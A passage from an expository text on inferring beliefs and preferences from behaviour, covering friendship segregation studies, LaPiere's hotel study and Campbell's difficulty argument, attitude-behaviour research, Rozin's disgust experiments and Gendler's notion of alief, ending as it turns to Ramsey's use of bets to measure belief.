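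To infer a preference from friendships, a researcher therefore has to compare the friends people have with the friends they could have had. Moody (2001), in *Race, School Integration, and Friendship Segregation in America*, did this for teenagers, using a national sample of schools drawn in 1994. More than 90,000 students could each pick up to five male and five female friends from a list of everyone at their school. In the 112 schools with enough answers, Moody compared pairs of students. On average, the odds that a student would name a given schoolmate as a friend were 1.84 times as high if the two were of the same race. Comparing pairs means that a school that is 90% white does not look segregated just because most of its friendships are between white students.

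But some students in the same school are more likely to meet than others. They take different classes and join different clubs, and they make friends through the friends they already have. When Moody accounted for shared clubs and school years, similar marks, family background and behaviour, and the tendency of friends' friends to become friends, the ratio fell from 1.84 to 1.26. Much of the apparent preference for one's own race therefore came from other things that friends had in common.

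The remaining 1.26 is an imperfect measure of preference. Some students may have joined a club because of who was in it, in which case the adjustment removed part of the preference along with the opportunity and made the figure too low. Moody also had no measure of where students lived or worshipped, which could make the figure too high.

Students' tendency to choose friends of their own race depended heavily on the school. It was almost absent in schools with little racial mixture and strongest in schools where two students picked at random had about a 65% chance of being of different races. In Moody's model, the ratio there is 1.62 for an otherwise average school, and it falls to 1.33 in the most mixed schools. One likely reason is that students from a small minority have too few peers of their own race to fill a circle of friends, so a preference for them may not show. Diverse schools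 also differed from one another. At one, which Moody calls Countryside High School, friendships split into a white group and a non-white group. At another, Mountain Middle School, they split between seventh and eighth graders, and students of different races mixed freely. Racial segregation was lower where clubs and teams were racially mixed.

Random assignment can deal with differences that statistical adjustment can't, because no one has measured them. Berea College in Kentucky used a random number generator to pair first-year roommates. In *Interracial Friendships in College*, Camargo, Stinebrickner and Stinebrickner (2010) followed the students who entered in 2000 and 2001. They asked students to name their four best friends at the college, without mentioning race, and then looked up the friends' race in the college's records. They left out students who had requested a particular roommate.

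By November of their first year, 35.0% of the 60 white students with a black roommate named that roommate among their four best friends, compared with 36.7% of the 321 white students with a white roommate. The researchers counted the few students who were neither black nor white as white. The shares who named the roommate as their very best friend were 16.7% and 16.5%. Black students with white roommates gave similar answers. Because the smaller group had only 60 white students, these results are consistent with a true gap of ten percentage points in either direction, but they show no sign that students who had to get to know each other got on less well across racial lines.

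### From a preference to a belief

Berea's students sorted strongly by race when they chose friends. The entering class of 2001 named their friends at the end of orientation, just before classes began. About 16% of students were black, but 69.6% of black students named a black best friend, compared with 5.7% of white students. Differences in opportunity to meet are a poor explanation, because the college assigned orientation groups, dormitories and campus jobs at random, clubs had not started meeting, and older students were not yet on campus.

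Camargo and colleagues suggest that the students had a false belief. New students may have expected to have less in common with people of another race, and so spent their first days with people of their own, although the roommates' experience suggests that the expectation was wrong. This explanation fits both findings, but the researchers are careful about it, because several other things could have produced the same choices:

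- Starting a conversation with someone of another race may feel awkward.
- It may be harder to judge whether someone from another background would make a good friend.
- A student may think that she would get on with people of either race but fear that they would turn her down.
- Her friends or parents may disapprove.

Camargo and colleagues reply that most of these involve some mistaken belief too. For example, talking to a stranger is most awkward when people expect to have nothing to talk about. That is fair, but it matters which belief is mistaken. A white student who keeps away because she expects black students to dislike her is wrong about their attitudes, but may be right about how much she would enjoy their company. Some preferences may not rest on a belief, as Crane and Farkas suggested of Juliet's meetings with white students. Asking the new students what they expected, as Manski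 recommends for economics, would help distinguish these explanations. But a direct question about race would give students the same reasons to flatter themselves as Smith's direct question did.

Friendships can also change beliefs, so it is risky to infer beliefs from friendships. White students who had started with a black roommate had more black friends in their second year than those who had started with a white one (15.9% of their friends compared with 5.4%, not counting the roommate). The first group may have learned that they had more in common with black students than they had thought, or may just have met their roommate's friends. The researchers could not tell which.

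### From a group to one person

Even if Berea's figures show that white students as a group expected to get on better with other white students, they do not show what any one student expected. If white students had chosen without regard to race, about 16% would have had a black best friend. The actual figure was 5.7%, which could mean that every white student was about a third as likely to choose a black best friend as chance would predict. It could equally mean that 64% of them would never choose one and the other 36% paid no attention to race. An observer can't tell from the percentage which is closer to the truth, or which kind of student he is talking to.

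Most white students with a white best friend would have had one by chance, since random pairing would give about 84 in 100 white students a white best friend and 94 in 100 had one. Friendships also depend on randomly assigned rooms, so two white students could arrive at Berea with the same beliefs and have quite different friends a year later.

Real differences between groups can be nearly useless for judging individuals. PRRI found that 73% of white Republicans named only white people, compared with 66% of white Democrats. If a white American is equally likely to be a Republican or a Democrat, learning that they named only white people raises the probability that they are a Republican from 50% to only about 53%.

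In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, a man named Alejandro sincerely says that people in wheelchairs are just as rewarding to befriend as people who walk easily, but he tends to act and react as though people in wheelchairs were not worth his time. Readers know this because Schwitzgebel tells them, but an acquaintance would have to find it out.

Suppose she knows only that none of Alejandro's ten close friends uses a wheelchair. If 1% of the people he might befriend use one (an invented figure), a man who chose his friends without regard to wheelchairs would have no such friend about 90% of the time, compared with 100% for a man who refused to befriend wheelchair users. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so the list of friends is hardly evidence that Alejandro refuses such friendships.

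She would learn much more from an office where three of his thirty colleagues use wheelchairs. If in five years he has often had lunch with each of the others but never with any of these three, lack of opportunity is no longer a good explanation. But he might be avoiding them because he is afraid of saying something clumsy, even if he fully believes they would be good company.

Alejandro's reactions would help to settle the question. He might stop listening when one of the three begins a story, or be surprised each time one of them is funny. Fear of being clumsy would not explain that surprise, which, like Juliet's, suggests that he expects little of them. Schwitzgebel would then count Alejandro, like Daniel, as an in-between case.

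## Hotels that served the guests they said they would refuse

Alejandro speaks better of people in wheelchairs than he treats them, and Daniel and Juliet have the same fault. People can also treat others better than they say they would. In the early 1930s, about 250 American hotels and restaurants served a Chinese couple. Nearly all of those that later answered a letter asking whether they would accept Chinese guests said they would not.

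### LaPiere's journeys

Richard LaPiere, a sociologist at Stanford University, reported the episode in *Attitudes vs. Actions* (1934). He already distrusted questionnaires. According to *Attitudes and Behaviour*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Frankfurt, in 1928 he had asked people in France and England whether they would have a black person in their home or admit a non-white guest to their hotel. Almost four in five said yes in France, and about one in five in England. Hotel policies fitted these answers, with more hotels excluding non-white guests in Britain than in France. But a policy is also only a statement, and LaPiere still did not know what hotels did when a non-white guest arrived.

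From 1930 to 1932, LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple. He had reason to expect trouble, because federal law restricted Chinese immigration and some states barred Chinese people from owning land or marrying white people. They stopped at 67 hotels, tourist homes and auto-camps (roadside sites for motorists) and at 184 restaurants and cafés. Only one of the 251 places turned them away, an auto-camp he called "rather inferior". He judged the service better than usual in 72 of the restaurants and cafés.

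Six months after the visits, LaPiere wrote to the establishments to ask, "Will you accept members of the Chinese race as guests in your establishment?" He asked the same question of places the couple had never visited, and received 128 answers from each group.

| Answer | Places the couple had visited | Places they had not visited |
|---|---|---|
| No | 118 | 113 |
| Unsure | 9 | 14 |
| Yes | 1 | 1 |

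Respondents at about 92% of the places the couple had visited wrote that they would refuse Chinese guests, compared with 88% at places the couple had not visited. A visit from two pleasant Chinese customers does not seem to have made respondents less likely to say they would refuse.

### Weak points in the comparison

Only about half of the places LaPiere wrote to replied, and those that didn't may have been more welcoming. Even if all of them had said yes, a large gap would remain, since the 118 refusals would make up 47% of the 250 or so letters, compared with one refusal in 251 visits.

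A more serious problem is that the person who answered the letter may not have been the person who served the couple. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) credits this objection to Dillehay in 1973. A waiter or desk clerk dealt with the guests, and an owner or manager probably answered the letter. If the owner disliked Chinese guests and the clerk did not, neither was inconsistent. In a small tourist home one person may well have done both jobs, but the figures don't separate such places from large hotels.

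LaPiere's presence cannot account for most of the difference. He was white, and staff may have been reluctant to insult his companions in front of him, but the couple also got service 31 times when he was absent, and only one place ever refused them.

The couple's appearance and manner are harder to discount. They dressed well, spoke English without a foreign accent and were, in LaPiere's phrase, "skillful smilers". His letter mentioned none of this and asked about "members of the Chinese race", so an owner who read it in 1932 probably pictured someone quite different. Ajzen and others pointed out in 1970 that the staff were responding to a young, prosperous, confident couple accompanied by an educated white man. An owner could sincerely intend to refuse the guests he imagined and still have no objection to this couple.

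Firmin (2010) observes in *The Seminal Contribution of Richard LaPiere’s Attitudes vs Actions (1934) Research Study* that the study would be almost impossible to repeat. Neither the couple nor the staff gave informed consent. Since 1964, American law has also forbidden hotels to refuse guests because of their race, so an owner who wrote "no" today would be admitting to an offence.

### What LaPiere meant by an attitude

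Textbooks usually present the study as evidence that attitudes do not match behaviour. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that this misreads the study. Psychologists now mostly use "attitude" for a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something. LaPiere used it for a pattern of behaviour in a certain kind of situation, which is close to what philosophers call a disposition. In his sense, an owner who served Chinese guests politely had a tolerant attitude, at least towards guests like these. He found a discrepancy between that attitude and the answer on a questionnaire, and his warning was about questionnaires.

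Sechrest (2010), in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, agrees with LaPiere and calls the usual puzzle about attitudes and behaviour nonsense. On this view, people infer attitudes only from behaviour, so an attitude cannot be inconsistent with behaviour in general.

This reading is fair to LaPiere, but it does not show that only the visits revealed the owners' real attitude. Answering a letter is also conduct. LaPiere's letter was artificial because nobody was asking for a room, but a Chinese family that wrote ahead to book one might have received the same "no" and had to sleep somewhere else.

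The replies to the letter are also poor evidence of what the owners believed. An owner answering "Will you accept" was stating an intention or a forecast, and as forecasts the answers were mostly wrong, at least for guests like this couple. An owner might have written "no" because he thought badly of Chinese people, because he thought his other customers did, or because "no" seemed the respectable answer. His reply doesn't show which reason he had, and neither does his serving the couple, since a hotel in the Depression had good reason to take anybody's money.

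### Easy refusals and hard ones

In 1963 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that owners who refused by letter and then served the couple need not have been inconsistent. He treated the letter and the visit as two tests of the same attitude, one harder than the other. Writing "no" to a stranger is easier than refusing two polite people at the desk, which means an unpleasant scene and the loss of a night's takings. A strongly prejudiced owner would refuse in both situations, and an unprejudiced one in neither. A moderately prejudiced owner would refuse by letter but give the couple a room when they arrived.

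For Campbell, true inconsistency is failing an easy test while passing a hard one, as if the jumper cleared 1.8 metres but failed at 1.2. A hotel would be inconsistent in this sense if it wrote that Chinese guests were welcome but turned them away in person. Only one place refused the couple, so at most one could have done this.

Campbell's argument also applies to people whose words are better than their deeds. Promising money is easier than paying it, so a moderately generous person may promise money but not pay it.

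In a 2012 study that fits this argument well, Howerton, Meltzer and Olson asked bed-and-breakfast owners for a honeymoon room. By email, owners were more likely to decline or ignore a man with a male partner than a man with a female partner, though they treated women in the two kinds of couple alike. When the researchers telephoned a different set of owners, all of them accepted. Both the emails and the calls asked for a room for a particular couple, so a mistaken picture of the guests is a less likely explanation here than for LaPiere's results. The difference was that refusing was more awkward by phone than by email.

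### Putting difficulty into numbers

The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, makes Campbell's idea exact. Test designers use it to place pupils and exam questions on a single scale. Applied to attitudes, it gives the chance that a person performs an act as

chance = 1 / (1 + e^-(t - d))

where t is the strength of the person's attitude, d is the difficulty of the act and e is a constant, about 2.718. When t and d are equal, the chance is one half. It rises towards 1 as the attitude grows stronger and falls towards 0 as the act gets harder. The formula can also be written in terms of odds, which are simply e^(t - d).

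To apply this to LaPiere's figures, let t be the strength of prejudice against Chinese guests, and suppose for simplicity that it was the same everywhere. Of the 128 places that replied by letter, 118 refused and 10 did not, so the odds of refusal were 11.8 and t - d, the natural log of the odds, was 2.47. In person, one place refused and 250 did not, so the odds were 0.004 and t - d was -5.52. The two values of t - d differ by 7.99, so one disposition could have produced both rates only if refusing in person was about 8 units harder than refusing by letter.

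If the difficulty of the letter is set at 0 and that of refusing in person at 8, the formula gives these chances for owners with different degrees of prejudice:

| Strength of prejudice (t) | Chance of refusing by letter | Chance of refusing in person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.03% |
| 2.5 | 92% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 99% | 5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 50% |

Eight units is a large gap, about the same as that between an act that 98% of people perform and one that 2% perform. Because prejudice surely varied from owner to owner, the gap would generally have to be even larger. Some of it may come from the embarrassment of refusing someone face to face, and some may arise because clerks are not owners and the couple were not the guests the owners had in mind.

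The calculation doesn't test Campbell's argument, because some difference in difficulty will fit any two rates. If half the hotels had turned the couple away, the gap would have been about 2.5 units and the formula would have fitted equally well.

A proper test has to observe the same people in both situations. If both acts depend on one attitude, nearly everyone who refuses in person should also refuse by letter. Under the Rasch model, any one owner is e^8 (about 3,000) times as likely to refuse only by letter as to refuse only in person, however prejudiced he is. A researcher could measure prejudice in some other way and check whether this ratio was the same for mildly and severely prejudiced owners. With three or more acts, such as refusing by letter, by telephone and at the desk, the order of difficulty should also be the same for everyone.

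LaPiere's study could not have tested Campbell's argument even if he had matched every letter to a visit, because only one place refused the couple. If its owner also wrote "no", that would fit the argument, but so many of the others wrote "no" that this owner would probably have done so even if Campbell were wrong.

### Following the same people

Later studies did follow individuals, and their results are mixed. In 1965 Linn asked female students whether they would release photographs of themselves with a black man to help improve race relations. Almost all the unwilling students later signed very few releases, but only about half of the very willing did what they had said they would. In 2002 Sheeran found the same pattern in health research. People who did not intend to exercise, use condoms or go for cancer screening rarely did so, but between 26% and 57% of those who intended to do these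 things failed to do them. Campbell's argument predicts this pattern when doing something is harder than saying one will do it.

The argument also predicts that people who say yes and then do nothing have weaker attitudes than people who say yes and act. Ajzen, Brown and Carvajal tested this in 2004 by asking people to contribute to a scholarship fund, first hypothetically and then with real money. People who agreed to the hypothetical gift but refused the real one had attitudes to contributing just as favourable as those of people who agreed to both. Sheeran found something similar for exercise. In unpublished data on marijuana, however, people who said they would not use it and then did had attitudes between those of consistent users and consistent abstainers, as Campbell would have expected.

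Forgetting may be part of the explanation. People who fail to carry out an intention often say they forgot, and they are considerably more likely to succeed if they are asked beforehand when, where and how they will act. A person can forget to act on a strong attitude. Explaining this effect by saying that a plan makes the act easier would stretch "difficulty" to include anything that prevents an act.

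Kaiser and colleagues avoided some of this vagueness in studies published in 2010 and 2015. They used the Rasch model to order 50 environmental behaviours by difficulty. They could predict how likely a person was to perform a behaviour from the person's place on the scale and the behaviour's difficulty. Ajzen and colleagues find these results encouraging but object that nobody has shown what the scale measures. It could be an attitude, a value or just a habit of behaving in certain ways. Someone who cycles to work, mends his clothes and keeps the heating low may do so because he believes the climate is in danger or because he is careful with money.

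### Matching the question to the act

LaPiere compared two overall rates, whereas later psychologists mostly calculated correlations, which can be high even when words and deeds differ widely overall. If every owner exaggerated his hostility on paper by the same amount, the letters would be far harsher than the conduct, but a ranking of the owners by their letters could still match a ranking by their conduct.

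In 1937 Corey measured students' attitudes to cheating and then let them mark their own tests. Their attitudes barely predicted who cheated. By the late 1960s at least 45 studies had compared attitudes with behavior, and Wicker's 1969 review found that the correlations were "rarely above .30" and often close to zero. Wicker doubted that people had stable attitudes that guided both what they said and what they did.

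Ajzen and Fishbein proposed a simpler explanation in 1977. Researchers had been measuring a broad attitude and then picking one narrow act, often because it was easy to observe. One study measured white people's attitude to black Americans and recorded whether they signed a petition for longer library hours after watching a black or a white person sign it or refuse. People have many reasons to sign such a petition that have nothing to do with race. Ajzen and Fishbein concluded that researchers should measure attitude and act at the same level of detail, matching the action, its target, the context and the time.

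Davidson and Jaccard provided a clear example in 1979. They asked married women about their attitudes and compared the answers with the women's use of the contraceptive pill over the next two years:

| Attitude measured | Correlation with using the pill |
|---|---|
| Towards birth control | 0.08 |
| Towards the pill | 0.32 |
| Towards using the pill | 0.53 |
| Towards using the pill in the next two years | 0.57 |

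A woman may approve strongly of birth control but not use the pill because she is trying for a baby. Asking her attitude to using the pill herself takes this into account, unlike asking her attitude to birth control in general. In 1995 Kraus combined eight studies that had directly compared broad and narrow questions like these. The average correlation with behaviour was 0.13 for attitudes to the object and 0.54 for attitudes to the act. On the same bell-curve assumption as for the implicit association test, a person with an above-average attitude has a 54% chance of acting more favourably than average when the attitude is measured with a broad question, and a 68% chance when it is measured with a narrow one.

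A broad attitude also predicts a broad pattern of conduct better than it predicts a single act. Thurstone, a pioneer of attitude measurement, remarked in 1931 that two men with the same attitude might express it in quite different acts. One man who favours the church may give it money and another may organise its picnic. In 1974, Fishbein and Ajzen asked people about 100 religious behaviours. General attitudes to religion usually predicted any one behaviour poorly, but their correlations with the total were between 0.61 and 0.71. One missed service is therefore much weaker evidence of someone's view of religion than a record of 100 behaviours.

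By this rule, LaPiere's question and the visits matched in action, since both concerned accepting guests, but not in target. Ajzen and colleagues still class his study among those in which people say they will do one thing and then do another. That seems to treat the question and the visits as more comparable than they were, because the couple bore little resemblance to the people his letter brought to mind.

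### How large the correlations are now

Meta-analyses since the 1990s have found much stronger links between attitude and behaviour than Wicker did. Four that covered many kinds of behaviour, published between 1993 and 2005, found average correlations of 0.36 to 0.47. Glasman and Albarracín found 0.51 in 2006 for newly formed attitudes to unfamiliar things. Intentions predict behaviour about as well, with an average correlation of 0.53 in Sheeran's 2002 summary of earlier meta-analyses, but the link weakens with time. In research on condom use, it fell from 0.60 after one month to 0.12 after a year.

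Some of this improvement comes from better questions, but some may come from how researchers measured behaviour. Correlations are usually higher when people report their own behaviour than when someone observes it, as LaPiere did at the hotel desk. If a person says in March that exercise is good and in April that he has been exercising, a wish to look healthy could have influenced both statements.

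The correlations remain low for race. The 2013 meta-analysis by Oswald and colleagues that found the implicit association test weak also examined what people openly said about other racial and ethnic groups. Those attitudes had a correlation of 0.19 with how people treated members of the groups, but this came from only three samples and the true figure could be zero. For small acts that people hardly notice themselves doing, the correlation was 0.04.

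Ajzen and colleagues attribute the mismatch between what people say and what they do to the old mistake of comparing a broad attitude with a specific act. They suggest asking people about particular decisions, such as hiring someone from a minority. LaPiere could similarly have asked the clerks whether they would turn away a well-dressed Chinese couple who arrived that evening with a white friend. Their answers would probably have been closer to what they did, but would have shown less about what they thought of Chinese people in general.

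## Avoiding what one says is harmless

LaPiere's hotel owners said they would turn Chinese guests away, but their staff let them in. In the opposite case, people agree that something is harmless but still avoid it. The American psychologist Paul Rozin has spent decades devising examples that are safe but unpleasant to think about. Philosophers disagree about whether people who avoid them have a belief they deny having, or something other than belief explains their avoidance.

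### Sugar, fudge and a cockroach

Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff (1986), in *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains*, tested 50 people. In the best-known test, participants watched an experimenter pour sugar from a shop packet into two clean bottles. They then received one label for sugar and one for sodium cyanide, a deadly poison, and chose which bottle to put each on. Most were more reluctant to drink sugar water made from the bottle they themselves had labelled as cyanide.

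In another test, participants ate a piece of chocolate fudge. The experimenter then offered two more pieces and made clear that both were the same fudge. One was a disc and the other was a realistic copy of dog faeces, and participants were strikingly reluctant to eat the second. People also disliked juice that had touched a dead, sterilised cockroach, and laundered shirts that someone they disliked had worn. Improbable Research's *Understanding Stigma with a ‘Dogfood Sandwich’* (2013) reports that dipping the cockroach lowered the juice's average rating by more than 100 points, which is over half the range of the -100 to 100 scale that Rozin often uses.

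In a later paper, *The Sympathetic Magical Law of Similarity, Nominal Realism and Neglect of Negatives*, Rozin, Markwith and Ross (1990) confirmed the original finding and then changed the label. One bottle was now labelled "not sodium cyanide, not poison", with a skull and crossbones also preceded by the word "not". The other was labelled "sucrose, table sugar". Participants saw sugar from each bottle go into a separate cup of fruit drink. They were less reluctant than those in the original study, but many still preferred not to drink from the cup with sugar from the "not poison" bottle.

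The fudge result is less secure. Simpson, Anthony and colleagues (2007) thought problems with the original method made the result hard to interpret. In *Food-related contextual factors substantially modify the disgust response*, they showed 105 people photographs, including some of chocolate shaped like faeces, and found that disgust depended considerably on whether people were thinking of the object as food. Because the study used photographs, it couldn't test who would refuse to eat the chocolate.

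### Paying to avoid a sweater

Rozin's participants often laughed at themselves or almost apologised. *Head versus heart* (Rozin, Grant and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people would also pay to act on such reactions. Students and people waiting for jury service in Philadelphia imagined wearing a new sweater for three hours, alone in their rooms. In one version, a convicted murderer had worn the sweater for a day, and it had then been washed thoroughly. Some people rated how unpleasant wearing it would be, some chose between it and an ordinary sweater, and some said how much they would pay not to wear it. Other students imagined renting a holiday flat and either rated it, chose between flats or named the most they would pay. The table gives the percentage who showed any reluctance.

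| Imagined object | Rating | Choice | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweater a murderer had worn (jurors) | 83 | 87 | 34 |
| Sweater with "convicted murderer" on its label (jurors) | 76 | 85 | 31 |
| Flat a murderer had rented (students) | 69 | 66 | 62 |
| Flat a murderer owned but had never visited (students) | 69 | 74 | 52 |
| Flat a man dying of tuberculosis had rented (students) | 75 | 67 | 39 |
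| Flat a man dying of tuberculosis owned but had never visited (students) | 18 | 26 | 8 |

Reluctance was less common in every row when money was involved, though some of the differences are small and each figure for the flats comes from fewer than 40 people. The same thing happened within individuals. Thirty-two students answered the sweater questions twice, two months apart, once with a rating and once with a sum of money, which gave 64 pairs of answers. In 20 pairs only one answer showed reluctance, and in 19 of those it was the rating.

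Rozin and colleagues conclude that money makes people follow their heads over their hearts. Another possible explanation is that people found the sweater only slightly unpleasant and didn't think avoiding it was worth a dollar, just as a mildly prejudiced hotel owner might refuse guests by letter but not at the desk. Under either explanation, the answers about money suggest that most jurors did not think the sweater could do them any real harm. However, the sums were hypothetical, and a few people named millions.

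The last two rows come closest to showing that a belief influenced the answers. Most students minded a flat where a man with tuberculosis had stayed, but not a flat he only owned. They seem to have considered how the disease spreads, and many may have believed, rightly or wrongly, that germs could still be there two months later. Students minded the flat about as much whether the murderer had stayed in it or only owned it. No theory of how harm spreads explains that very well, and the word "murderer" alone may have put them off.

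### The glass walkway

Some reactions persist even when a great deal is at stake. In March 2007, a glass-floored walkway opened 4,000 feet above the floor of the Grand Canyon. A reporter saw one woman clutching the side with one hand and a guard's arm with the other, afraid to move towards the transparent centre. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2008) argues that such visitors are completely sure the glass will hold, since nobody with even slight doubts would willingly step onto it.

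Gendler also rules out several other explanations. The visitors are not lying or deceiving themselves, because they readily say that the walkway is safe. They have not forgotten that it is safe, because they would then do something more dramatic than hesitate. People in Rozin's experiments do not think there is even a small chance that throwing a dart at a friend's photograph will hurt the friend, because they are not relieved afterwards to find the friend unharmed.

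Gendler's own explanation is alief, an automatic state in which a cue sets off a thought, a feeling and a readiness to act, all together. Someone on the walkway sees a cliff edge, feels afraid and has an urge to step back. Aliefs come from past experience and from evolution, and people can't adopt or drop them at will. Someone who sets her watch five minutes fast may hurry when she looks at it, even though she remembers setting it fast.

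The "not poison" label is Gendler's best evidence. "Not poison" and "safe to consume" mean much the same, and a person can know this but still react differently to them. If participants had been drawing conclusions from the label, it should have reassured them. They seem to have reacted instead to the word "poison" and the skull.

The philosopher H. H. Price described a related case in 1969. A man steps into a muddy street to avoid walking under a ladder, but when he is about to miss a train he walks under it without a qualm. Price called this a half-belief. Gendler replies that a glass bridge over a chasm would be different. She thinks she could cross it to save her child, but she would still shudder, and to catch a train she might have to close her eyes, which would remove the visual cue without making the bridge any stronger.

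### Does the avoidance involve reasoning?

Mandelbaum's *Against Alief* (2013) presents Gendler with a dilemma. If an alief can contain a complete thought, such as "that bottle contains cyanide", it looks much like a belief. If it only links ideas together, it cannot explain what people do. Someone who thought of cyanide, then of danger, then of avoidance would have no reason to avoid the bottle rather than the window or the experimenter's forehead. Mandelbaum contrasts avoidance of the bottle with a 2008 study in which holding a warm cup of coffee made people friendlier in general, not friendlier to the coffee. Later attempts to repeat that study failed.

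This argument is weaker than it looks. A rat that falls ill after drinking sweetened water avoids sweetened water but still drinks plain water. An association learned from experience can evidently be specific to one thing, whether or not the rat has thoughts structured like sentences.

Mandelbaum's argument from inference is better. People will pay more for a sweater that a celebrity they admire has worn, but a 2011 study by Newman, Diesendruck and Bloom found that the premium is much smaller after the sweater is washed. People seem to reason that washing removes something the celebrity left behind, though few would say they believe this. If they merely associated the sweater with the celebrity, washing it should not weaken the association. Mandelbaum suspects that they have an ordinary but unconscious belief, acquired without good reason, which contradicts what they say.

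But fans may want a souvenir as the star left it, or one that still smells of him. And 83% of the jurors who rated the murderer's sweater still found it unpleasant after a thorough wash, though Rozin and colleagues did not ask about an unwashed one, which might have been worse. The argument from inference depends heavily on the result of the celebrity study. Chan, Jin and colleagues have designed a preregistered replication of that study in *Revisiting celebrity contagion and the value of objects*.

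Mandelbaum also points out that many beliefs resist evidence. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, people became more confident in their views after reading mixed evidence, and members of doomsday cults have become more devoted after the predicted day passed. A state can therefore be a belief even if evidence does not change it. Still, the cult members defended their predictions, whereas Rozin's participants agreed that their reaction was silly.

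The participants' reluctance to drink was also too mild for people who believed there was cyanide in the cup. Someone who put the chance at even 1% would surely refuse, and would want to stop the next person from drinking too. Mandelbaum could answer that the hidden belief affects only some of what a person does, but then it explains much less than beliefs usually do.

### Knowing better and giving in

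Superstitions seem to involve more thought than a shudder does. In 2008 the psychologists Jane Risen and Thomas Gilovich published experiments on the feeling that it is unlucky to tempt fate. In one, students imagined coming to class with or without having done the reading, then estimated how likely the teacher was to call on them. Those who imagined being unprepared gave higher estimates, although the teacher would not know who had done the reading. In another, people thought a Stanford applicant was less likely to get in if he wore a Stanford T-shirt before hearing the result. Risen and Gilovich suggested that tempting fate brings a bad outcome vividly to mind, which makes it seem more likely.

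Replications have had mixed results. A project across many laboratories found the classroom effect again in 2018, but at about half its original size. At that size, if one student imagined being unprepared and another imagined being prepared, the first would give the higher estimate only about 55% of the time. In 2020 a second project tested 754 students at four universities chosen to resemble the original one and did not find the effect.

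If the effect is real, a simple division between belief and alief does not easily explain it. The superstition seems to have influenced the students' probability estimates, which are verbal reports of what they expected rather than automatic reactions such as flinching.

On a common theory, people have a quick intuition, and slower reasoning corrects it if they notice a mistake. To explain such behavior, Risen argued in 2016 that noticing a mistake and correcting it are separate steps. People can see that an intuition makes no sense and still go along with it, which she calls acquiescence. In a 1994 study by Denes-Raj and Epstein, people could win money by drawing a red bean from a bowl. Many preferred a bowl with, for example, 7 red beans in 100 to a bowl with 1 in 10. Some said they knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance with more red beans.

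Risen's account, acquiescence, fits Price's ladder well. Walking round a ladder usually takes little effort, so the man gives in to a feeling he does not take seriously, but he stops when giving in would make him miss his train. The account also fits the smaller effects that Rozin found with money. It fits the walkway less well, because a visitor who walks to the centre trembles even though she has not gone along with her fear. Alief explains her trembling better, though acquiescence does explain why someone would leave a harmless drink on the table. Risen's account describes what people do once they have the original intuition, and neither account settles whether that intuition is a belief.

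### Old words and mixed cases

Other critics see no need for a new kind of mental state to explain Gendler's examples. Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that ordinary beliefs and desires explain many of them. A person can believe that fudge is clean and also want not to feel sick while eating it. Owens (2014), in *A Defence of Dispositionalism*, thinks that everyday language already has enough words for such states. "Fear", "disgust" and "habit" do cover most of these examples. Muller and Bashour (2011), in *Why Alief is Not a Legitimate Psychological Category*, accept that feelings and habits deserve more attention, but object to reserving "belief" for what is rational and putting the rest in a separate category. Albahari (2013), in *Alief or belief?*, proposes using context to decide whether to say that someone believes something.

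On Schwitzgebel's view of belief, these cases are mixed to different degrees. The trembling visitor says that the walkway is safe, would bet on it and walks out onto it. She lacks only calm, so she seems much closer to full belief than Juliet, whose expectations and decisions also conflict with what she says. Gendler denies that her examples are in-between beliefs, since the people in them have not half forgotten anything and do not change their minds with their moods. But she agrees that something is amiss when alief and belief conflict, so she and Schwitzgebel disagree mainly about how to describe the visitor.

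### A flinch and a refusal to buy a ticket

Trembling on the glass walkway is weak evidence of doubt. Suppose half of the visitors who are certain the glass will hold tremble anyway. Then even if every doubter trembles, trembling at most doubles the odds that a visitor has doubts. Walking out is much better evidence of confidence. If a visitor values the walk at $30 and considers a fatal fall as bad as losing $10 million, walking out makes sense only if she thinks the chance of collapse is below 3 in a million. Few people do this calculation, and some may just follow the crowd, but hardly anyone would walk out believing the floor might well break.

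Suppose another visitor calls the glass perfectly safe but refuses to buy a ticket. She decides this at home, with no drop in view, and sticks to it when her family teases her. Her refusal is better evidence of doubt than a flinch, because she has had time to set a passing fear aside. It is still not conclusive, because she may be certain both that the glass will hold and that she would hate every minute.

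Her behavior toward other people would help tell these explanations apart. If she only dislikes heights, she can happily let her children cross the walkway, but if she thinks it might collapse, she will try to keep them off it. She might also say whether she would use an opaque floor that was no stronger. Someone who fears the view would be much happier with that floor, but someone who doubts the structure would not. An engineer's report should reassure the person who doubts the structure but do little for the one who fears the view.

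Many Americans resist drinking recycled water, even where water is scarce. Rozin, Haddad and colleagues (2015), in *Psychological aspects of the rejection of recycled water*, surveyed more than 2,000 people. About 13% said they would definitely refuse to try it, 49% were willing and the rest were unsure. Refusal can be deliberate, expensive and lasting, as when someone votes against a treatment plant and buys bottled water for years. If he does this because he thinks filters fail, he would not serve the water to guests, and good test results should eventually change his mind. But a minority in the survey would not accept the water after any treatment, even if it was purer than bottled water. Some of them may believe the water keeps a taint no test can find, while others may know it is clean and have decided, on reflection, that they would rather not drink it.

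## Money staked on political facts and on the end of the world

Someone who refuses recycled water because he hates the thought of it might still bet that a laboratory would find it clean, since he can win the bet without drinking any. A bet can therefore help separate what a person believes from what he likes. Researchers have offered money in this way to two groups whose stated beliefs outsiders find hard to accept as sincere: Americans whose answers to factual questions flatter their own party, and Christians who expected the world to end in May 2011.

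### How a bet measures confidence

In 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in *Truth and Probability* for using bets to measure belief. He rejected the idea that confidence is a feeling, because people feel almost nothing about the things they take most for granted. He proposed measuring a belief by how far a person would act on it. Suppose a walker at a crossroads thinks he knows the way but could cross a field to ask someone. The further he would walk to ask, the less sure he must be of the road.

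Finding the worst odds a person will accept is a more exact version of the same idea. Ramsey thought this method basically sound but saw two problems. An extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many, and some people enjoy or dislike betting itself.

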